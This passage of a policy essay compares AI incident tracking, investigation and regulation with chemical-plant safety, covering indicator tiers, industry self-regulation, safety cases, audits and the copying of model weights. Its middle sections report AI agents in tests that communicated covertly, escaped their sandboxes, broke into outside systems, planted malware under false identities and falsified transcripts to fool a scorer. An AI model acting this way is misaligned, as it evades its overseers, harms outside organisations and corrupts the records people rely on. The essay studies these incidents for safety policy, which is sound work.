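| Tier | Possible AI counterpart | Could a developer count it today? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Confirmed serious misuse; theft of model weights; an agent breaks into an outside organisation's systems | Only the cases somebody discovers |
| 2 | A safeguard bypass that staff catch late, with little harm; an agent reaches the internet from a sealed test | Partly, by searching old logs |
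| 3 | A filter blocks a harmful answer; a monitor stops an agent; staff suspend an account | Yes, for hosted models |
| 4 | Overdue safeguard tests; agent runs without monitoring; access permissions nobody has reviewed | Yes, from the company's own records |

Tier 4 is the best place to start. A developer can count overdue tests without a theory of AI behaviour, and publishing the total would do little to help an attacker. Tier 3 events are easy to count but hard to interpret. If a filter blocks twice as many answers this month, the developer may have more customers, more people attempting misuse or a stricter filter. To find out which, it would have to divide the number of blocked answers by the number of requests and run the previous filter on a sample of the same traffic.

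Researchers have begun to count some AI incidents publicly. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of which combined overreach with deception. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* grades signs of lost control from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental compromise of the controls). A list of known cases can show what kinds of failure occur but not how often, because nobody outside the companies knows how many runs went well or how many failures went unreported.

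### The agents that left their tests

OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic reported that its own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI's case was larger and belongs in Tier 1, but lower-tier events had begun two months earlier.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May, during training, an agent that was supposed to work alone left a note for other agents in a shared software store. Agents later reached the internet through the same store. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. By 4 July the agents' activity had knocked the store out of service. The security team closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the store, which also erased the agents' messages. The people leading the response did not know what the internal team had seen. The tests resumed,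 and within days the agents had set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broken into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July. The company linked it to the intrusion the next day and disclosed the link on 21 July.

OpenAI therefore had warning signs and failed to pass them to the right people, much as BP had. It also restarted the tests before it understood what had gone wrong. Even a simple Tier 4 count might have helped, because the company already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since the company refined its monitoring with hindsight.

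It would also have been useful to check whether agents gave up when they could not find a legitimate solution, because the test relied on their doing so. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident came from those 198. A count of agents still working on those 198 tasks would have shown that agents weren't giving up.

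OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Setting this rule in advance addresses the problem in Mylius's scenario, where a team watches an agent more closely instead of stopping it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found six (about one in 23,500), belonging to three incidents, in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. Because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other, the models had an internet connection when they had been told there was none. In the most serious incident, a model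 reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data.

A small program that tried to reach the internet from the test environment every hour would probably have exposed Anthropic's mistake. It would have been less useful against OpenAI's agents, which found an unknown flaw and escaped. A developer can also identify incidents months after they happen, whereas a refinery can't go back and measure a leak that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic's review began on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April.

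On 5 August, the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI both disclosed that more AI agents had escaped their tests, according to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026). One agent had created false identities to plant malicious software. A senator's letter, reproduced by Capitol Releases (2026), quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while".

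### Who investigated, and on what terms

OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, under the oversight of its own Safety and Security Committee, according to its first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026). It published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face had already released its own account.

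METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI limited the period they could examine to 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

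The agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and how the company had investigated and planned to respond. These would show why nobody acted on the signs in May. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation like this. Unlike NTSB investigators, the researchers depended on an invitation, and they acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

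Anthropic described its own inquiry as a "blameless postmortem" and said it was discussing an outside review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts. METR's *Updates*, whose latest entry is dated 5 November, lists no separate review of those incidents.

### Why AI incidents are harder to count

People usually notice when chlorine escapes, but the record of a model helping someone with a weapon may look like an ordinary chemistry lesson. If the model is open-weight, the developer has no record to check. Victims of a break-in may not notice it either, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had detected the intrusion. A low Tier 1 count is therefore weak evidence of safety, and developers should report how hard they looked for incidents as well as what they found.

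Records can also be false, because an AI agent, unlike a flight recorder, may have a reason to alter them. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read them. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. In October, METR argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical security systems. An outside test of OpenAI's internal monitoring found several new weaknesses that month.

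A model may behave better or worse in tests than in use. It may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. But one of Anthropic's models mistook real systems for part of a simulation and did things it had reasoned would be wrong on the real internet. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure in its test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model was given the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public service. A developer can infer little about its public service from a count of such behaviour in tests unless it measures both.

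Reporting also has drawbacks. midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reports that after OpenAI's disclosures, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and sent the company 16 questions, and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter. European officials have reportedly questioned both companies too. These are reasonable responses to a serious breach, but they may discourage companies from reporting smaller ones they find in their own logs. A full account can also help attackers or expose trade secrets. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations affected, and OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from its models' reasoning.

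*Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public learned of OpenAI's internal failures only because its agents attacked an outside company. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed, but it looked for them only after OpenAI's case became public.

The most serious limitation is that AI has had too few catastrophes to test indicators against. Leveson could check leak counts against decades of major chemical accidents, but AI developers have no such history, so nobody knows whether blocked requests, escapes from tests or overdue checks best predict a disaster. The Hugging Face case suggests that unauthorised communication between agents deserves attention, but the warning signs of a single accident are easy to find afterwards. Until there is more evidence, developers have good reason to count several kinds of event and keep the raw records, so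 that later investigators can test indicators nobody has thought of yet.

### Proposals for an AI investigation board

In July, METR proposed that AI companies track incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that the researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This access would depend on the companies' consent.

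Others want a public body that can investigate without consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports a call by two experts, Arnold and Llerena, for a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel evidence. Fortune has also argued for a regulator with that power. Unlike an NTSB-style investigator, a regulator that investigates may have to examine its own mistakes and would be asking for candour from people it could later punish. Congress had created neither by early December 2026.

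The bills on reporting would meet only part of the need, because a duty to notify the government doesn't give anyone the job of finding out why an incident happened. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require companies to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents within days, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

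Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Read literally, that could exclude both companies' 2026 incidents, which began in tests. It would be better to base the reporting requirement on where the effects occurred. An agent that attacks a fictional company inside a sealed test is doing what the testers asked, but it is an accident if the agent reaches a real company's servers.

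An investigation board would also need its own computing budget. METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI provided credits and unusually high usage limits for the work, but a public investigator shouldn't have to ask the company it is investigating for either.

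## Regulators, audits and industry self-regulation

Investigators can explain an accident, but somebody else has to make companies act on the findings. In May 2026 a chemical tank at a paper mill in Washington state failed and killed 11 people. Ten months earlier, an inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service", according to Scripps News' *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). There are three main ways to press a company to act on a known problem like this. A government can require the company to run a safety management system, a government can require it to convince an authority that its site is safe, or companies can hold one another to a code through their trade association.

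### Management systems, safety reports and trade associations

American process safety law mostly requires companies to have management systems. The Clean Air Act requires a plant to list its hazardous chemicals, develop scenarios for catastrophic accidents, and write and carry out a prevention plan (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). OSHA's process safety standard is similar, and the company largely checks itself. At least every three years, it must certify that it has audited its own compliance, using at least one person who knows the process. It must then document a response to each finding, record that it has corrected any deficiencies, and keep the two latest audit reports. The auditor can be an employee, and the company doesn't have to send the report to OSHA. Inspectors can ask for the report when they visit, but planned inspections can be rare, as they were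 at Texas City.

Under the Seveso directive, the operator of an upper-tier site must send a national authority a safety report showing that it has identified the major hazards, taken the necessary measures against them and made the plant adequately safe and reliable. The authority gives its conclusions before the operator builds or starts the plant, and it must prohibit operation if the measures are seriously deficient. The operator reviews the report at least every five years, and inspectors normally visit every year. A Seveso operator therefore has to make its case first, whereas an American inspector has to find a violation. The Seveso approach only works if the authority's staff can judge whether the operator's case is sound.

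Responsible Care, the trade association's scheme, began in Canada, and the American industry adopted it in 1989, five years after Bhopal. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s. People who didn't live near a plant judged all chemical companies together, so an accident at a careless company harmed careful ones too. The association therefore made all its members adopt six codes containing over 100 practices, on subjects including process safety, pollution and emergencies. The codes required a company to keep reducing its releases, for example, but did not specify by how much.

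Enforcement was mild, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. Von Knebel writes in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)* that members rated their own progress each year on a scale from 1 (no action) to 6 (reassessing practices already in place). By the early 2000s the association had not expelled anyone for non-compliance. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

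### Evidence on Responsible Care

King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the emissions that 3,606 American chemical facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a relatively benign one. Then, for each branch of the industry and each year, they predicted a facility's emissions E* from its number of employees s:

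E* = α + β₁s + β₂s²

A facility that emitted more than E* was dirty for its size and type.

Companies with dirtier facilities were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used a model that compared each company only with itself over time, but few companies joined or left during the period, so the model was based on few changes in membership. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

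The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members kept improving at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards non-members. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, later found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the programme began. The programme may have protected reputations better than it reduced pollution. The main argument against self-regulation without sanctions is that a poor performer can join and look the same as everyone else.

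Emissions are a poor guide to accidents, because a plant can cut its routine releases without making an explosion any less likely. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) counted 304 accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at non-members' plants, according to the slides for their *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*.

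Members' plants might have been more dangerous than other plants to begin with. To allow for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a factor that made companies more likely to join but had no effect on accidents: the share of a company's toxic emissions that came under separate federal air pollution rules. A company that had to cut those emissions anyway gave up less by joining. By this method, they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year.

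The larger figure is hard to believe. It implies that, without the programme, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate non-members actually had. The corresponding figure for accidents involving process safety or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes is 6.70, which can't be higher than the total because these accidents are a subset of it. The two figures come from separate models, and each effect is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Membership may well have prevented some accidents, but the data can't show how many.

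In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry spokesman responded to the early criticism by saying that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. From 2003 the association also required members to obtain outside certification or face removal. Members still chose their own auditors, who visited a sample of each company's sites, at least six for a company with 26 to 40.

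Two studies tested whether third-party certification helped by comparing members' improvement with non-members' after certification became compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used data from 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants.

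These are probably the most useful results for AI, because they concern outside audits that companies buy for themselves. But a study of rare events can easily miss a real improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that members and non-members each had 40 accidents before certification, and that non-members had another 40 afterwards. Members' accidents would have to fall to about 20 for the difference to be statistically significant. If certification had prevented a quarter of members' accidents, the study would probably have found no significant effect.

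The effect of the mandatory rules is even harder to measure. OSHA's standard and the Seveso directive applied to nearly every large plant in their territory, which left researchers no obvious comparison group. The Responsible Care studies don't help, because members and non-members were both subject to federal rules. Accident trends are also inconclusive. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that accidental releases that injured or killed people have risen by nearly 50 per cent in recent years, but a change in production or reporting could account for part of the rise. The best evidence for the rules comes from investigations of single accidents such as Flixborough, where a practice that is now compulsory was missing. These investigations show that the practices can prevent accidents, but not how many accidents the rules have prevented.

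### American chemical safety in 2026

The United States is loosening its rules based on this thin evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency strengthened its accident prevention rule in 2024, partly by requiring an outside audit after certain accidents. It is now rewriting the rule to remove what it considers duplication and unnecessary burdens, according to the regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office.

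The Chemical Safety Board has survived, but it is weak. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports that the Trump White House had asked Congress in five budget requests to abolish the Board, and that early in 2026 it had only two members and no quorum. Congress gave it $14 million for the fiscal year that ended in September, according to ASSP's *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026). The American Chemistry Council, the association that runs Responsible Care, lobbied to keep the Board. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*, the Council's spokesperson called the Board's reports a valuable resource. Companies evidently find an expert investigator useful, though the Board is also easier for them to support because it can't fine them.

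In November the Chemical Safety Board renewed a warning about equipment that lets operators shut off a leak remotely, and linked the lack of such equipment to three disasters in 2019. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) notes that the Board's recommendations on the subject to OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency had been open for more than two years.

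### AI laws in December 2026

The American states that regulate frontier AI have mostly followed the management-system approach. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires a published framework, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers explained in *New York RAISE Act* in November 2026.

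Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published by the law firm Morrison Foerster in July 2026, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028.

California lets a developer write its own safety framework and penalises it for not following that framework. This is stronger than Responsible Care, where breaking the code had no practical consequences, but it shares a weakness, since a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. The fines are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for California's fullest duties, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

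The European Union can go much further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web described these powers that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month, over the agents that had escaped from their tests. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers don't extend to the incidents it most wants to examine.

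Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to Seveso because it would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, similar to the resident government inspectors already at American nuclear plants. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

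Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, by which time developers may have replaced their models several times. Detailed rules go out of date quickly even in industries that change more slowly. According to von Knebel, the law required about 13 per cent of what was in Responsible Care when the programme was new and about 75 per cent by 2000, so a programme meant to go beyond the law mostly repeated it. A member of the association's staff thought such a programme needed reviewing every five to seven years, which would be far too slow for AI.

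Voluntary codes can give legislators something to copy. The federal programme against terrorism at chemical sites borrowed its vulnerability assessments from Responsible Care's security code. Similarly, the frameworks that California now requires of AI developers are documents that companies had started to write on their own. A law can also stay useful for longer if it states the result a developer must demonstrate and leaves the choice of tests open. Someone must then judge the demonstration, and a safety case sets out the argument and evidence for them to assess.

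### Safety cases

In 1965, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written safety cases into their frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but not most of the method.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that most AI safety cases start too late. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases begin when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because testers did not find a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A fuller case for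 an AI model would also cover what the developer left out of the training data, which design it rejected as too hard to monitor, and who will watch the model after release.

They also find gaps in the arguments. In one published sketch, a claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no reasoning to connect the two. They warn that the exercise could turn into "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to confirm a decision it has already made. A good document isn't enough either, since the tank in Washington failed even though the contractor's finding was correct.

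Feakins and colleagues argue from established practice and do not measure how many accidents safety cases have prevented. Their advice on acceptable risk is also incomplete. British regulators expect a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the possible loss is human extinction, hardly any cost is disproportionate, so this principle would forbid almost every AI release unless someone first decided what probability is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, treat that as a social and political decision. Britain worked out its own approach to tolerable risk after a public inquiry into nuclear safety.

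Bloomfield and Rushby, who helped develop structured safety cases, doubt that current AI testing can support one for a critical system. They distinguish how safe a system is from how confident anyone can be in that answer, two questions that developers often merge. Engineers can defend aviation's very low failure limits because they understand how the parts work. With a large language model, they have to rely on testing it from the outside, which gives "very low confidence".

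Better testing would solve only part of the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft accident has been caused by software that failed to meet its safety requirements, and that the requirements themselves were wrong. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. An AI company could likewise pass all of its tests and still miss a danger because it chose the wrong tests.

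They consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers in writing a safety case. Their remedy is to attach doubts to the argument, which they call defeaters, and to require the developer to refute each one or openly accept it as residual risk. Suppose a developer claims that its model gives novices no serious help with a biological weapon, because novices with the model did no better in a trial than novices without it. A sceptical reviewer might attach these doubts (the example is invented):

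| Doubt | What could answer it |
| --- | --- |
| The trial lasted a week, but a real user could go on for months | A longer trial, or monitoring that follows an account over months |
| Customers can fine-tune the model | Repeat the trial on a fine-tuned version, or don't offer fine-tuning |
| The model recognised the trial and held back | Compare its behaviour in tests that look like ordinary use |
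| The trial was too small to detect a modest effect | State the largest effect it could have missed |

Bloomfield and Rushby also want someone to write the opposite case, arguing that the system is unsafe. This would be especially useful to a regulator with few staff, because it could start from the strongest objections instead of thinking of them all itself.

Some safety arguments need less testing because they show that an accident can't happen. A nuclear power station, for example, can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this argument as much stronger than any calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Developers can make a few arguments of this kind about a model's surroundings, such as that it has no network connection, but rarely about the model itself.

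### Auditing AI companies

A regulator also needs to know whether the evidence in a safety case is true. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors check developers' safety claims using non-public information such as training records, governance documents and staff interviews. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as the released model, because a model can do harm while only staff are using it.

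The proposal has four assurance levels. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as the baseline for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to soon reach the second, at which auditors see more confidential material and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

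An audit report would state the assumptions it depends on and would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. This suits AI better than a fixed audit cycle. OSHA's three-year cycle would be much too long for a model that changes every few weeks, and even Illinois's yearly audit could be out of date within a month.

Responsible Care's certification is a warning for AI auditing, because it used outside auditors and researchers could not detect any benefit. The reasons may have been that auditors checked only whether a management system was in place, which a company can have on paper without becoming safer, and that members picked the auditors. Brundage and colleagues try to address both problems. Under their proposal, auditors would choose their own tests, disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and standard contracts would stop companies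 from shopping for a lenient firm. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one Congress set up for accounting firms after the Enron scandal. They have not settled who should pay for the audits, and as long as the developer does, an auditor who finds too many problems may lose a customer.

King and Lenox describe a more encouraging precedent in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and did so twice, and in one of those cases the Commission ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few operators, and regulation limited competition between them. AI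 has few leading developers too, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator can yet shut down a model based on an auditor's findings.

The best argument for leaving much of the work to developers is that they often know more about their models than any regulator does. The commission on BP's 2010 oil spill used similar reasoning when it recommended that drilling companies copy Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note, however, that nobody had yet shown that such a programme reduced accidents. They conclude from their own results that self-regulation should supplement government regulation.

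A regulator that relies on self-regulation may also learn less about the companies it oversees. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?*, as quoted by von Knebel, found that Responsible Care members had fewer planned OSHA inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. If membership was weak evidence of safety, OSHA was failing to inspect some plants that it should have. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by treating a clean audit as a reason not to hire its own testers.

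Nobody could currently repeat King and Lenox's study for AI. They could compare members of the programme with non-members only because American law made every large chemical plant report its emissions in the same way. AI companies publish different tests of different models, and there are too few leading developers for statistics to show whether audits work, even over many years. Legislators who want to know whether Illinois's audits do any good will have to learn from individual failures. Auditors would therefore need to keep records of what they saw and concluded, so that after a serious incident an investigator can check whether the last auditors missed the cause, or found it and were ignored.

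## Where the comparison fails: hazards that can be copied

Permits, inspections and accident investigations all depend on the authorities being able to find the hazard, which they usually can at a chemical plant. The material stays in its tank unless it escapes, and then it becomes more dilute as it spreads. Planners rely on both facts when they decide how far a tank should be from the nearest houses.

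Suppose a one-tonne container leaks 1 kilogram of chlorine a second into a wind of 5 metres a second. (The figures are invented and the calculation is simplified.) The average concentration C at a distance x downwind is the leak rate Q divided by the volume of air that flows through the cloud each second, which is the wind speed u times the cloud's cross-section A:

C(x) = Q / (u × A(x))

If the cloud's width and height both grow in proportion to distance, its concentration falls a hundredfold each time the distance increases tenfold.

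| Distance downwind | Cross-section of the cloud | Chlorine in the air |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 m | 200 m² | 345 parts per million |
| 1 km | 20,000 m² | 3.4 parts per million |
| 10 km | 2,000,000 m² | 0.03 parts per million |

American workplace safety researchers treat 10 parts per million of chlorine as immediately dangerous to life or health, and this cloud falls below that level about 600 metres from the leak. The container is empty after 17 minutes. The last of the gas takes another 33 minutes to travel 10 kilometres downwind, so the emergency is over within the hour. A real cloud can stay dangerous much further from the leak, because chlorine is heavier than air and stays close to the ground, especially on a still night, but it still thins out as it spreads, and the leak still stops once the container is empty.

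A file of model weights can be shared without the sender giving anything up. A one-terabyte file, for example, takes a little over two hours to send over a fast home connection. If everyone who has the file sends it to one new person in that time, there are 1,024 copies after ten rounds, or about 22 hours. Every copy is as capable as the first, whereas if 1,024 people shared the tonne of chlorine, each would have less than a kilogram.

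Copying also reverses some of the advice on inherently safer design. A chemical company can limit its worst loss by dividing a stock among ten depots, since a thief who gets into one depot takes only a tenth. If an AI company keeps a copy of a model in each of ten data centres, and each has a 1 per cent chance of theft a year (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft is about 10 per cent a year, and a thief who succeeds at any of them gets the whole model.

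The model file doesn't decay, though it may become less useful to an attacker. A model that is good at finding flaws in today's software becomes less dangerous as people fix those flaws. Running a large model also requires specialised chips, which, unlike the file, can't be downloaded.

### Four ways a capability spreads

A dangerous capability can spread beyond its first developer in four ways. The developer may publish the weights, or somebody may steal them. A rival may train its own model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. Another developer may reach the same capability independently once doing so becomes cheap enough.

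Open release is the easiest route to measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days between each open-weight model's release and the earliest public release of a closed model that scored as well. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2026. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the full lag is probably longer.

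The lag in hacking ability is similar or somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on a later model, GLM-5.3, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated that estimate in *The Epoch Brief* in October. The longest recent figure, eight months, comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It covers general capability and dates from tests in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier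 by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The estimates differ because they are based on different tests and models, but all the recent ones are between two and eight months. Open-weight models that catch up also tend to have weaker safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

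The clearest public cases of model theft involve people who already had permission to use the model. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on an internet forum. A year later the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither model was dangerous by today's standards. A stock check can show that a plant has lost a tonne of chlorine, but it would not have revealed either leak, because the original files were still in place.

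Determined governments are harder to stop. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's secrecy, and concludes that key AI ideas would leak even from a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium before it could test a bomb in 1949. A government that stole model weights would need only enough chips to run them, so the theft would be closer to stealing a finished bomb than the plans for one.

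A developer can distil a rival's model without breaking into its systems. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and improved their own models with the answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary use. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American science adviser Michael Kratsios later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Both accusers have an interest in the matter, Anthropic as a competitor and Kratsios as an official of a rival government.

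A distilled model may not acquire everything the original can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well below the newest closed models at hacking. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 per cent and the leading American models 76.2 per cent. In general ability, though, it was only about three months behind when its weights were released. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters may explain the difference, because they block advanced hacking questions and a rival collecting Claude's answers would therefore get few on that subject.

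If that is right, a filter meant to stop misuse also slows copying. But a simpler explanation is that Moonshot put less effort into training for cyberattacks. Open-weight models are not always weakest at hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model about six months behind in general ability and only about four months behind in hacking.

The evidence for independent rediscovery is less direct. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a difficult science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. These are prices for using a model, and a rival that wants the same capability must first pay to train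 one. Roodman's longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers mathematics, science and games of skill, and the price of help with weapons may not follow the same trend.

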